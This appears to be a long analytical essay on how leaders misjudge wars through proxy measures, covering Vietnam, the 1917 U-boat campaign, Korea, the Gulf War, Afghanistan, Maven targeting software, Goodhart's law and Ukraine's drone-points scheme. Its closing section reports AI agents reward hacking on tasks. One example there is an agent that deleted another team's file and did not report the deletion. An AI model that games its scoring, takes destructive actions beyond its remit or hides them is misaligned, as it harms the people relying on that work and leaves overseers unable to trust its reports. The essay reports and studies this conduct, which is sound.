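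A low body count can mislead in the opposite direction. Colonel Donald Seibert's brigade reported few enemy dead, and he began to wonder whether his tactics were wrong or his men too cautious. Daddis recounts that after a review, Seibert concluded that his men were doing their job of protecting the area and the enemy was avoiding them.

A pure measure of performance does not satisfy the rule either. In Blanken and Lepore's model, it depends only on what the commander does, so it gives the same reading in good conditions and bad. The number of targets struck is close to a pure measure of performance. Their second proposition therefore does not directly cover the kind of measure that military software can most easily supply, although their warning about incentives still applies to it.

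### What Washington knew

Blanken and Lepore argue that the leadership in the Vietnam War was too optimistic, and for evidence they rely heavily on Westmoreland's visit to Washington in November 1967, when he spoke of light at the end of the tunnel. But by their own definitions, Westmoreland was on the commander's side of the model. They also cite a consensus in Saigon and Washington that the war was being won, but several of the civilians whom the model predicts his figures would mislead were much gloomier than he was.

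McNamara came back from Saigon in late 1965 thinking the odds were even that there would still be no decision by early 1967. On 18 December, President Johnson asked him whether victory was uncertain no matter what the military did. McNamara agreed and added, "We have been too optimistic." In November 1966, before the official statistics showed that the war had passed the crossover point, he wrote to Johnson that it was impossible to predict when that would happen. *Cumulative Dynamics and Strategic Assessment* (Friedman 2013) quotes this memorandum and many similar ones. Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser and an enthusiast for bombing, wrote that nobody could say when falling Viet Cong morale would end the war. Daddis thinks that McNamara's doubts were never strong enough to shake Johnson's commitment to a non-communist South Vietnam. If so, better measures might have done little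 to shorten the war.

Some of the pressure for good numbers also came from the top. In October 1963 the State Department's intelligence bureau used the kind of statistics McNamara trusted to show that the war was going badly. He was furious and asked Rusk to make sure it did not happen again, though by December he was himself admitting that the war was going badly. In August 1967 MACV's new intelligence chief told his officers that headquarters would not accept a higher figure than the one the press already had. He knew which number his superiors wanted and had not been misled by the measure.

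Friedman argues that leaders can persist for years without success even when their information and reasoning are sound. The usual theories treat war like a slot machine with unknown odds, where each loss is a reason to lower one's estimate of the odds. He thinks many wars are instead cumulative, meaning that effort builds towards a point at which the enemy breaks. If an enemy is certain to give up within ten years, and equally likely to do so in each of them, the chance of victory in the first year is one in ten. After five years without victory, only five possible years remain, so the chance of victory in the next year has risen to one in five and a rational leader can be more hopeful than at the start.

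That result depends on the leader being sure that the enemy will break eventually. Suppose the leader instead starts out thinking there is an even chance that it never will. After five years without victory, that chance has risen to two in three, but the chance of victory in the coming year has also risen, from one in twenty to one in fifteen. Advisers looking at the same record could therefore argue in good faith for fighting another year or for withdrawing.

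This shows only that fighting on could have been reasonable. Friedman concedes that his documents, which government bodies compiled, may overstate how hard the judgments were, because officials had an interest in excusing their mistakes. But his account shows that officials most needed to know how many more soldiers the communists were willing to lose. They could not learn this from the body counts, which only let them estimate roughly how many soldiers the communists had already lost.

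## Four other wars in which leaders misjudged victory

The American trouble with numbers in Vietnam might have been peculiar to that war, so this section examines four very different wars: Germany's submarine campaign against Britain in 1917, the advance into North Korea in 1950, the 1991 war against Iraq, and the American war in Afghanistan from 2001 to 2021. For each, it covers what leaders relied on, what they concluded, what they missed, how the mistake came to light and what harm it did.

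Saying that leaders misjudged a victory assumes some correct way of judging it. In *Failing to Win* (2006), the political scientists Dominic Johnson and Dominic Tierney describe two ways in which people decide who has won a war. In score-keeping, people compare what each side gained and lost with what it set out to achieve. In match-fixing, they judge by what they expected beforehand, by a few striking events, and under pressure from politicians and the press.

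The public can judge a military operation in a way that contradicts its results. In 1975 Cambodian forces seized an American cargo ship, the Mayaguez. Forty-one American servicemen died in an operation to recover about forty sailors, whom the Cambodians were already releasing, and the American public treated it as a triumph. The intervention in Somalia in 1992 and 1993 saved many thousands of people from starvation, but Americans remember it as a failure, largely because eighteen of their soldiers died in one battle in Mogadishu. Israel finished the 1973 war with troops on the Egyptian side of the Suez Canal, but Israelis had expected an easy win, and many felt they had lost.

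Score-keeping is partly subjective, because someone has to decide which aims count and how much. Johnson and Tierney also deal mainly with judgments of past events, but a leader deciding whether to stop has to judge a war that is still going on. A leader could also avoid every bias they describe and still go wrong by counting the wrong thing, as Germany's admirals did.

### Germany's tonnage target

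By the end of 1916 Germany was holding its lines in France but could not win there, and a British naval blockade was cutting off its food and fuel. The navy proposed to do the same to Britain through unrestricted submarine warfare, in which German submarines, or U-boats, would sink ships around the British Isles without warning, including those of neutral countries. Hundreds of Americans had already died in German submarine attacks (Gay, 2026, *Germany Unleashes the U-Boats*), so the plan obviously risked bringing the United States into the war.

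Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff (1916), the chief of the naval staff, argued for taking that risk in a memorandum of 22 December. He estimated that 10.75 million tons of shipping kept Britain supplied. He expected the U-boats to sink 600,000 tons a month, or 3 million tons in five months. He also expected fear to keep away two-fifths of the 3 million tons of neutral shipping, or another 1.2 million tons. Together, the losses would come to 4.2 million tons, or 39 percent of the total. He thought Britain could not stand this and would have to ask for peace within five months, before the harvest of 1917. He wanted to avoid war with the United States if possible, but he expected American troops and money to make little difference in so short a time.

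The navy's forecast of its own performance was almost exactly right. Herwig's *Total Rhetoric, Limited War* reports that the U-boats sank an average of 629,862 tons a month in the first four months and 506,069 in the next two. That is about 3 million tons in the first five months. The Americans were also slow to arrive, with only 225,000 soldiers in France by the end of 1917. But Britain had not asked for peace by 1 August.

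Tonnage sunk was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for an aim that could not be measured directly. The navy assumed a fixed connection between lost ships and hunger, and between hunger and surrender. Britain spent 1917 weakening the connection between lost ships and hunger. Its bakers mixed other flours with wheat, which saved about thirteen weeks' supply. Its farmers ploughed up about a million acres of grassland. The navy's experts had thought the British too undisciplined to ration food, but by the end of the war a government food controller was buying and selling 85 percent of what the country ate. Four ships could carry a day's grain for the whole country, so the government gave grain priority over other cargoes. Herwig calculates that changes in production and consumption at home eventually freed 6.7 million tons of shipping, more than twice what the U-boats sank in those first five months.

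The experts had also treated the poor American wheat harvest of 1916, about 640 million bushels, as normal, when a usual harvest was about 900 million. Holtzendorff's staff dismissed the idea that merchant ships might sail in convoys with armed escorts, because they thought a convoy would be an easier target. But U-boats sank only 393 of the 95,000 ships that crossed the Atlantic in convoy.

British admirals watched the same tonnage figures as the Germans and came to the same conclusion. In April 1917 Admiral Jellicoe, the head of the Royal Navy, told a visiting American admiral that Germany would win unless Britain could stop the losses, and that he saw no way to stop them. Britain then adopted convoys, which Gay says the navy opposed, and sinkings fell. So tonnage had some value as a measure, but neither side knew how much lost tonnage would force a surrender, and the British could change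 that amount.

Herwig also blames the small size of the U-boat fleet, which had only about 32 boats on patrol at any one time. This fits poorly with his other evidence, since the fleet sank as much shipping as the navy had promised. More boats might have beaten Britain, but that means the navy had set its target for sinkings too low.

It is hard to say how far the calculation caused the decision. According to Herwig, the chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, endorsed the campaign mainly because of the navy's statistics, and even its opponents argued on the navy's terms. But one opponent, Karl Helfferich, had also made a political argument in February 1916, warning in a secret memorandum reported by The Spectator (1917) that submarine attacks would probably force America into the war and might harm Germany more than Britain. Other supporters wanted revenge for the blockade or feared another winter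 of war. Field Marshal Hindenburg remarked the day before the decision that things could not get any worse, a belief that could make the gamble seem worth taking even without a very good forecast.

The United States declared war on 6 April 1917, and by the summer of 1918 half a million of its soldiers were at the front. The Russian Empire collapsed within about two months of the campaign's start, which might have greatly improved Germany's position if America had stayed out. Germany may also have lost a chance to negotiate. The German parliamentary inquiry of 1920, which Gay reprints, found that the government had itself encouraged President Wilson to mediate in 1916.

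### The advance to the Yalu

The dispute over prisoners prolonged the Korean War from 1952, but a mistake in the war's first autumn had already ruined a chance to end it much earlier. By September 1950 the North Korean army had confined the UN force to a small area around the southern port of Pusan. On 15 September General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the UN force from Tokyo, landed troops far behind enemy lines at Inchon. Within two weeks the North Koreans were fleeing and Seoul was back under South Korean control.

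The UN had asked its members to help South Korea defend itself and to restore peace. After the Inchon landing, the United States and its allies set out to destroy the North Korean army and unify the country. The victory encouraged this larger aim, but the idea was older. Korean War Online's *Crossing the Parallel*, which reproduces a US Army history, shows that MacArthur was already talking in July about occupying all of the North. President Truman approved a conditional policy on 11 September, four days before the landing. The resulting orders let MacArthur cross the 38th parallel, the old border, provided that no major Chinese or Soviet force had entered North Korea and neither country had announced or threatened intervention. On 3 October the Chinese foreign minister, Zhou Enlai, told the Indian ambassador that China would intervene if American forces crossed. The advance continued, although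 this warning arguably meant that the condition was no longer met.

Truman met MacArthur on Wake Island on 15 October. General Omar Bradley (1950) put together a record of the meeting, *Substance of Statements Made at Wake Island Conference*, in which MacArthur predicted that organised resistance would end by Thanksgiving. Asked about the chances of Chinese or Soviet interference, he replied, "Very little." He thought China could get no more than 60,000 men across the Yalu River, its border with Korea, and that his aircraft would slaughter them if they tried to reach Pyongyang, the northern capital. Bradley wanted a division for Europe by January, and MacArthur offered the 2nd Infantry Division.

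MacArthur's confidence in his aircraft had some basis. His intelligence staff had studied the summer's fighting and found that a North Korean division needed more than 200 tons of supplies a day. By early autumn some divisions were getting about a tenth of that, mostly because of bombing. The staff also attributed at least a third of the enemy's casualties to air attack. Cohen (1988), in *The Chinese Intervention in Korea, 1950*, calls this faith in air power solidly based, but the evidence came from fighting the North Koreans. A North Korean division had 200 trucks, while a Chinese division had none. Chinese troops marched at night, hid by day and could fight with far fewer supplies. MacArthur's analysts treated their lack of trucks and guns as a sign of weakness, but it also gave the bombers fewer targets. A program trained on the summer's data could make the same mistake, and its good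 record against the North Koreans would make people slower to suspect it.

Large Chinese units had started crossing the Yalu a day or two before the Wake Island meeting. They attacked on 25 October and destroyed several South Korean regiments. Three days later an intelligence assessment quoted by Korean War Online argued that the best time for China to intervene had long since passed. On 30 October MacArthur's intelligence chief, General Willoughby, questioned sixteen Chinese prisoners himself and decided they were stragglers. The CIA suggested that the Chinese had come to protect power stations on the river. The Americans also intercepted a Chinese order for 30,000 maps of Korea, which army intelligence thought was enough for thirty divisions (Rose 2001, *Two Strategic Intelligence Mistakes in Korea, 1950*). By mid-November thirty Chinese divisions were in Korea, but MacArthur's headquarters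 had identified only twelve.

The misjudgment was partly due to Chinese deception. After their first attacks, the Chinese broke off and disappeared, which the UN commanders took as a sign of defeat. The Chinese commander, Peng Dehuai, later wrote that he had feigned weakness to draw the enemy deeper into the country.

The mistake became clear in the last week of November, when 300,000 Chinese troops attacked just as MacArthur began what he expected to be the final offensive. His headquarters raised its estimate of Chinese numbers from 70,000 to almost 210,000 in five days, which was still about 90,000 too low. UN forces retreated some 200 miles and lost Seoul again. The 2nd Infantry Division, which MacArthur had been ready to send to Europe, lost a third of its men and nearly all its equipment. By late December many American commanders were making the opposite error and doubted that they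 could stay in Korea.

Rose blames the failure on arrogance in Tokyo, where MacArthur and his staff thought no Asian army could stand up to American power, and on a belief in Washington that Moscow made all of China's decisions. The CIA's own papers give good support to the explanation about Moscow. Arrogance is a less convincing explanation, at least by November, since Cohen quotes a message in which MacArthur called the Chinese first-class soldiers. Cohen thinks the analysts had enough evidence to do better, but paid too much attention to how many men and weapons the Chinese had and too little to how they fought. At least one official, Edmund Clubb, who ran the State Department's China office, read the signs correctly and argued throughout November that China had large aims.

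### A gate that was still open

In 1991 a mistaken report may have helped to end the Gulf War too early. Iraq had occupied Kuwait the previous August, and an American-led coalition was fighting to drive it out. The coalition's commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, also wanted to destroy the Republican Guard, Saddam Hussein's best troops. At a briefing in November 1990, quoted by the U.S. Naval Institute (1993), he told his subordinates that damaging or surrounding the Guard would not be enough.

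Bombing began in January, and Schwarzkopf wanted it to destroy about half of Iraq's armour in the area before he attacked on the ground. He needed battle damage assessments to know when it had. These are estimates of what each strike destroyed and how that affected the enemy's ability to function. His headquarters, Central Command, accepted many of the pilots' claims, but intelligence analysts in Washington, who worked largely from overhead images, could confirm far fewer destroyed tanks.

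The dispute has never quite ended. Defense.info's article *The Fog of War Never Lifts* (2025) defends the damage claims Central Command made in 1991 and after the American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. It says that Iraq lost 3,700 of its 4,280 main battle tanks in 1991 and that the analysts were therefore wrong. But Iraq lost many of those tanks to ground forces, so the final total cannot settle how many the bombers had destroyed before the ground attack. The total, about 86 percent, also doesn't show which tanks survived. If the survivors belonged to the Republican Guard, Schwarzkopf's forces could have eliminated most of Iraq's tanks and still failed to do what he had ordered.

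The ground attack began on 24 February. On 27 February Schwarzkopf announced that "the gate is closed" on the Guard. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Escape*, he was confused about where his own forces were and how the Guard planned to get away, and his announcement increased the pressure for a ceasefire. President George H. W. Bush stopped the war after a hundred hours of ground fighting, and much of the Guard escaped.

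Bush's own account leaves open whether he would have continued the war had he known that the ring around the Guard was still open. In a passage that Hersh quotes in *What happened in the final days of the Gulf War?*, Bush explained that fighting for another day, until the ring closed completely, might have led to accusations of slaughtering men who were trying to flee. He added that the coalition had agreed to free Kuwait, not to destroy Iraq's forces. The first remark suggests that he knew the ring was still open, unless he was explaining the decision using something he learned later. The second would have been a reason to stop regardless of where the Guard was.

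At the ceasefire talks, Schwarzkopf agreed to let the Iraqis fly helicopters, and Saddam soon used gunships against the revolts that broke out in Basra and other cities. Jamieson quotes Schwarzkopf's later admission that the request should have made him stop and think. Allowing the flights was a separate mistake from stopping the war early, and nobody can know whether another day of fighting would have saved the rebels.

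Whether the war ended too soon depends on the goal used to judge it. The coalition had achieved its aim of freeing Kuwait, with few American deaths, but the war ended at least a day too early to fulfill Schwarzkopf's order to destroy the Guard. Colonel Douglas Macgregor, who fought in the war, later compared it to Chancellorsville, a brilliant Confederate victory in 1863 that brought no lasting benefit.

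### Twenty years of progress in Afghanistan

The United States went into Afghanistan in 2001 to destroy al-Qaeda, the group behind that year's attacks on New York and Washington. It then set out to defeat the Taliban, who had sheltered al-Qaeda, and later to rid the Afghan government of corruption. CBS News' *20-year U.S. effort in Afghanistan "marked by many failures"* takes this history from the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), an American office that audited the rebuilding effort. By 2009 officials no longer considered al-Qaeda a problem, and the first draft of the new military strategy left it out. By its original aim, the United States could have claimed victory and withdrawn, but it had since taken on a much harder task. One official who helped design the Afghan army told SIGAR that American troops were supposed to leave by 2004.

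Officials had a great deal of data, but much of it described individual projects because the government contracted out so much of the work. SIGAR's *The Risk of Doing the Wrong Thing Perfectly* (2021) examines how agencies monitored those contracts and whether they assessed their combined effect in fields such as health or education. The title describes the danger of judging each project on its own terms. A contractor might build a school on time and to specification in a district that the Taliban were about to capture. The project would count as a success, though it had done little to produce a government that could survive.

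Staff turnover made this worse. John Sopko (2020), who headed the office, told Congress that most American soldiers, diplomats and civilian staff left the country within a year. Officials who stay for a year can see a school open, but they usually leave before anyone knows whether it will stay open. Their successors start again with new plans and often new measures.

Some measures did point to failure. The American-led military command estimated how many districts the Afghan government controlled or influenced, and the share fell from 72 percent in late 2015 to 54 percent in late 2018. The command then stopped making the estimates, saying they did little to help its commander make decisions. It may have been right, since control of a district is hard to define, but the public lost one of the few measures closely tied to the war aim just as that measure was getting worse. MACV had likewise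 dropped the militias from its count of the enemy in 1967, when the true figure would have been embarrassing.

On 8 July 2021, as the last American troops were leaving, President Biden compared 300,000 well-equipped Afghan troops with about 75,000 Taliban and said it was highly unlikely that the Taliban would take over the whole country. Kabul fell on 15 August. The official troop count included men who existed only on the payroll, but even an accurate count would not have shown how many would fight once the Americans left.

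By January 2020 the war had killed more than 2,300 American service members, and rebuilding alone had cost $133 billion, according to Sopko. SIGAR finished *What We Need to Learn*, its review of the whole effort, as the Afghan government was collapsing. In a passage quoted by The Fiscal Times, Sopko called the overall picture "bleak" if the goal was to leave behind a country that could sustain itself and posed little threat to American security.

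SIGAR's reports are good evidence of poor measurement but weaker evidence of what leaders believed. The office existed to find waste, and it studied rebuilding more closely than combat. Many of the officials it interviewed said they had doubted the war for years while their superiors described steady progress in public. If the superiors shared those doubts, as several of Johnson's advisers did in Vietnam, they were using the optimistic figures to defend the war, and the figures did not cause anyone to misjudge it.

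### Comparing wars that went wrong

Bad data cannot be the common cause of these failures. The German navy knew how many ships it was sinking, and MacArthur's staff had sound figures on North Korean supplies. Schwarzkopf's announcement, though, was wrong. In Afghanistan, the figures for a single project might be good, but the goal it was meant to serve kept changing.

Each judgment depended on what other people would do next, which is the closest thing to a common cause. German leaders needed to know how the British would respond to a shortage of ships, and MacArthur needed to know whether and how China would fight. The judgment in Iraq depended on what Saddam would do with his remaining troops, and the one in Afghanistan on whether government soldiers would hold out alone. Leaders had much weaker evidence about all of these questions than about their own forces.

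Better technology would have helped in some of these cases. In the autumn of 1950 the main UN army in Korea received only three or four reports a day based on aerial photographs, and it was short of interpreters to question prisoners. Software that reads images and translates speech might have found many more of the hidden Chinese divisions. A reliable live map might have shown Schwarzkopf that the road out was open. But a more accurate count of sunken ships would not have helped Holtzendorff.

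These cases also can't show that relying on numbers makes leaders misjudge wars, because this section includes only wars that leaders misjudged. Suppose leaders rely heavily on some count in eighty out of a hundred wars, and misjudge one war in five whether they use a count or not. They will misjudge twenty wars, including sixteen in which they relied on a count. A historian who studied only those twenty would find a misleading count in four out of five and might well blame the counts, although they had made no difference. To see this, the historian would also have to look at the sixty-four wars in which leaders relied on a count and judged correctly. Johnson and Tierney's examples have the same limitation, since the two had little reason to write a chapter about a war in which the public verdict matched the results.

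Knowing how a war turned out also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. In September 1950 General Walker, who commanded the army around Pusan, doubted that he could break out on schedule. MacArthur pressed ahead anyway, and within days the North Koreans collapsed. Two months later MacArthur was just as confident and unwilling to listen to doubts, and he was disastrously wrong. Heeding every warning would have prevented the retreat from the Yalu, but it might also have prevented the landing at Inchon.

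Historians can also detect excessive optimism more easily than excessive pessimism. An overly optimistic leader fights on and is proved wrong, while an overly pessimistic one may make peace, and then nobody finds out what would have happened otherwise. Historians know that Jellicoe's despair in April 1917 and the American gloom of December 1950 were excessive only because Britain and the United States kept fighting. If either government had acted on that advice, historians might now describe its decision as a realistic response to the figures.

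## What military AI systems optimise

The staffs who estimated Britain's shipping in 1916 and North Korea's supplies in 1950 chose their own figures and did the sums themselves. Software now does much of this kind of work in the American armed forces. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort begun in 2017 to bring AI to soldiers and analysts. Its main contractor is the data company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, estimates that the system has roughly 80,000 users, based on Palantir's statement that the number doubles every six months.

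### One launcher's path through Maven

Suppose the army in the rocket war has Maven, and one of its drones films a truck under some trees. Maven puts the video on a single map with satellite images, radar data, intercepted signals and the positions of the army's own units. In 2024 the American command for the Middle East drew on 179 data sources this way, according to CSIS. The hard part is getting incompatible formats to work together, but combining the data saves a lot of labour. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, says staff used to spend about 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it.

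AI does more at the next step. A computer-vision model trained on images of launchers puts a yellow box around the truck. An analyst then accepts or rejects the label.

If the analyst accepts the truck as a target, an algorithm proposes aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, and the analyst compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Some of this may be ordinary arithmetic. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) notes that armed forces have used programs with fixed rules for decades, for example to work out an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Someone then chooses an option and orders the strike. After conversations with Palantir, Rozouvan reported in *Special Report*, an article for the defence publisher Janes, that parts of the chain can run automatically once a person has approved the target.

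Defense One (2026) lists battle damage assessment among Maven's components. Drones film what happens to a target, and image recognition could help assess the damage, since a burnt-out truck looks different from an intact one.

The army now knows fairly well whether the truck was a launcher, which aircraft could reach it soonest and whether it burned. It still does not know how many launchers the enemy would have to lose before wanting a ceasefire, or whether the enemy would keep to one. No step has dealt with whether a quiet border is worth another month of war. People have to answer those questions somewhere else, and their answers would not change how Maven processes the truck.

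The published evidence of Maven's value is mostly about speed and volume. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using it matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had relied on more than 2,000. An American official credits computer vision with a tenfold increase in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold increase. Maven helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. An army under rocket fire has good reason to want this speed and volume, but these measures of performance would look just as good in a war that was making no progress. In April 2025 the US Government Accountability Office found that the Pentagon had yet to set concrete goals for the wider command-and-control effort to which Maven belongs, and to track progress towards them.

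### Detectors, planners and summaries

Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war at Georgia Tech, says decision support systems are "where the real action is" in military AI (quoted in Georgia Tech's *Jon Lindsay on NPR's Short Wave Podcast*). The term covers programs with very different tasks and different criteria for a good result.

A target detector is the easiest of these systems to test. Its developers adjust it until its labels match the ones people gave the same pictures. They can then measure how often it misses a launcher and how often it mistakes a bus for one. An army can also check some of the results on the ground.

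A program that compares plans has to predict the result of each, then rank the results. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes predictions that follow physical laws from those that depend on people. Software can accurately estimate when a column of trucks will reach a bridge, but whether the defenders will hold the bridge is much harder to predict, because there are no accurate models of such behaviour and little data from real wars. The program also needs a rule for what makes one plan better than another, and better predictions don't settle which rule to use. It may recommend waiting if the rule is to lose as few soldiers as possible, or an assault if the rule is to take the bridge quickly.

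Language models can turn all this into prose. Developers train them to predict text and then adjust them, often towards answers that people rate highly. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the government's mapping and imagery agency, says the models can help analysts interpret the enemy's intentions and find patterns across thousands of detections. CSET warns that the models can also produce false information that sounds confident, and made-up justifications for it.

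When a detector makes a mistake, it draws a box around the wrong object, and an analyst can check the picture. A language model might wrongly claim that the enemy's rocket force is close to collapse, citing 40 burnt launchers as evidence. All 40 might be real, and the error would be in the inference, which no picture can confirm and which is much closer to what a leader has to decide. Omissions can also pass from one program to the next. If drones see launchers in fields but not workshops in cellars, a summary of their detections will mostly be about launchers.

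### Four forms of Goodhart's law

A score can be a fair guide to what matters and still mislead people who use it to make decisions. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen, which it calls regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The regressional form needs only an imperfect score. In their simplest model,

M = G + noise

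where M is the score and G is the true contribution to the goal. A target can get a high score because it matters or because the noise happened to favour it. Picking the highest score therefore selects partly for noise.

Suppose a program scores possible targets, and the scores have a correlation of 0.5 with how much destroying each target would contribute to the war aim. Suppose also that scores and contributions both follow bell curves, and measure each in standard deviations above its own average. A target's expected contribution is then half its score. The more candidates the program searches, the higher the best score will be:

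| Candidates searched | Score of the best one | Its expected contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.9 |

Widening the search from 100 candidates to 10,000 does find better targets, raising the expected contribution from about 1.25 to 1.9. But the gap between score and contribution grows by the same amount, so a leader who takes the scores at face value will be more over-optimistic after the wider search.

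*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, suggests that this is the easiest form to beat, because statistics can correct for it. Anyone who knew the correlation was 0.5 could halve the scores. But to know the correlation, an army would need a record of what its past strikes had contributed to the war aim, and it usually has only a record of what they destroyed.

In the extremal form, the highest scores come from conditions in which the usual relationship between the measure and what it stands for no longer holds. In ordinary fighting, a field with more military vehicles may well contain a more dangerous unit, but the field with the most vehicles might be a scrapyard. MacArthur's staff made a related mistake in 1950 when they judged Chinese divisions by what they had learned from North Korean ones.

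Selecting harder on a bad score can be useless or harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the result depends on the tails of the gap between the score and the goal, roughly on how common very large errors are. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is an aid convoy that the program mistakes for the best target, and that bombing it would badly damage the war aim. The chance that a batch includes such a convoy rises from about 10 percent with 100 candidates to near certainty with 10,000, and the program will rank any convoy it includes at the top of the list. The wider search then makes the program's first choice worse, and the army depends on a person to notice the mistake.

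The causal form arises when acting on a situation breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Radio traffic might be a good sign of how many enemy units are active. If the army bombs the relay towers, the traffic will drop sharply while the units stay where they are. An analyst who still estimates the number of units from radio traffic will conclude that most of the units have gone.

In the adversarial form, someone else exploits the measure. During the Vietnam War, the United States placed sensors in the jungles of Laos and used computers to choose targets along North Vietnam's supply routes. In *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025) call the project mildly successful at best and say the enemy easily fooled it.

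Decoys could do the same to an image detector. Suppose the enemy hides 100 real launchers under netting and parks 50 inflatable ones where drones can see them. The decoys look more like the detector's training pictures than the real launchers do, so they get the highest scores. The army strikes the top 60 targets and hits 50 decoys and 10 launchers. If it assesses the damage from the same kind of picture, it will count 60 launchers destroyed. Maven's many data sources are a partial defence, because a decoy that fools a camera may give off no heat or radio signals. The enemy then has to fake those signals too, which costs more.

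### When the target list never runs out

Finding targets used to be slow enough to limit some air campaigns. Aviv Kochavi, who commanded Israel's armed forces until January 2023, said that they once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that an AI-based system produced 100 in a day during the fighting of May 2021. After the Hamas attacks of October 2023, Israel reportedly used several such systems, including Gospel, which recommended buildings to strike, and Lavender, which marked people as suspected militants.

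Kochavi's figures are better evidence that target production had stopped being a bottleneck than of how much faster it had become. Taken literally, they mean that the daily rate rose about 700-fold, but they compare a mostly quiet year with a day of intense fighting and do not show that the targets were equally important.

Suppose an air force starts with a list of 500 targets and strikes 50 a day. If its analysts find 5 new ones a day, the list will run out on the twelfth day. If software finds 100 a day, the list will have grown to 1,100 by then.

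When a target list runs out, commanders have to tell their government that nothing is left to hit by the standards they have been using. The government then has to stop, accept less valuable targets or try something else, and making that choice may lead it to ask what the bombing was for. If the list never runs out, the government may not be prompted to ask. This is conjecture, since a government can ask at any time, and an empty list may lead it to widen the bombing. An empty list can also give a government a bad reason to stop, because it does not show that the war is won and may only mean that the enemy has hidden well or that there were too few analysts.

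Barrett-Taylor and Wilde argue that targeting systems build up a picture of the enemy from moment to moment out of whatever sensors detect, so that the enemy is "ever-present, thus never defeated". Whether that happens depends partly on how the program makes its list of targets. If it reports the 100 best candidates each day, the list will stay the same length however weak the enemy gets. If it reports only candidates above a fixed score, the list will shorten as the enemy runs out of equipment or gets better at hiding it. A shrinking list would be some evidence of progress, which a commander who saw only the 100 best candidates each day would not get.

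### Ukraine's points for verified hits

Ukrainian military units earn points for verified strikes on Russian targets and spend them on drones and other equipment in an online market, under a programme called the Army of Drones Bonus. Mills's *How warfare has been 'gamified' in Ukraine* dates the programme to shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, and its revamp to 2025. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says units used points to order equipment worth 14 billion hryvnias between the start of 2026 and about April. The programme doesn't need AI, but it shows what happens when an army ties rewards to the same kind of count that targeting software produces.

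In late 2025 a unit got 12 points for killing a soldier, 25 for hitting a drone operator and 40 for destroying a tank, according to DroneXL (2025). The reward for killing a soldier had risen from 2 points to 6 and then to 12. Suppose a drone crew can expect either to kill four soldiers in a day or to destroy one tank. At 6 points per soldier, the four kills earn 24 points and the tank earns 40. At 12 points per soldier, the kills earn 48, so a crew that wants points will switch from tanks to soldiers.

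Mykhailo Fedorov, who ran the scheme as deputy prime minister and is now defence minister, said that the increase from 2 points to 6 doubled the number of enemies killed in a month. He told Politico, according to Euromaidan Press, that units were killing so quickly that Ukraine could not deliver new drones fast enough. After the later increase to 12 points, The Independent reported that the units had killed or wounded 18,000 Russian soldiers in September 2025, twice as many as in October 2024.

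The points were probably not the only reason drone crews hit more infantry. An official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Ukraine changed the rewards because Russia was pulling its vehicles back from the front and sending small groups of infantry forward instead. Crews would have hit more infantry in those conditions even without a bonus. Still, about 90 percent of the army's drone units were taking part, which suggests the points matter to them.

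The ministry keeps revising the scheme. On 4 December 2026 it announced that air defence units would earn five times as many points for hitting jet-powered drones as for hitting slower propeller-driven ones (Laichter 2026, *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*). Such changes let the ministry respond when the enemy adapts. MACV, by contrast, did not change its estimate of Viet Cong guerrillas and militia for well over a year.

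Its defenders have other good arguments. Fedorov says the scheme has given Ukraine verified battlefield data for the first time, and the Ministry of Defence uses it to manage the war. The points also help the ministry identify effective units and weapons. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, adds that units' purchases show which drones they prefer, so the government can place larger, longer-term orders with manufacturers. It also quotes a platoon commander whose unit was sceptical at first but soon changed its mind. An article from the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences responds to the charge that the scheme turns killing into a game by arguing that it is no more macabre than the sniper competitions armies have long held.

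Verification removes much of the false counting that went on in Vietnam, but it does not make a hit more valuable to the war aim. Fedorov described a "self-reinforcing cycle" in which killing more infantry earns a unit more drones to kill more infantry. A unit guarding an important but quiet road would get little from this cycle, so the kind of commander Blanken and Lepore describe, who maximises the measure, would ask to be moved.

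The ministry counted nearly 820,000 hits in 2025, or about 68,000 a month. In 2026 it had counted more than 800,000 by mid-June, or about 145,000 a month, according to *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets*. The monthly rate had more than doubled, and the war was still going on in December. The hits may nevertheless have prevented a Russian breakthrough. Ukraine designed the points to direct drones and effort, not to decide when to negotiate, and there is no sign that its leaders use the total that way.

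### AI agents that cheat on their tasks

A drone crew that chases points still has to hit something, but AI agents (language models that carry out tasks over many steps) sometimes get a good score without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking.

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent, the worst result (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Faisal describes one run in which an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

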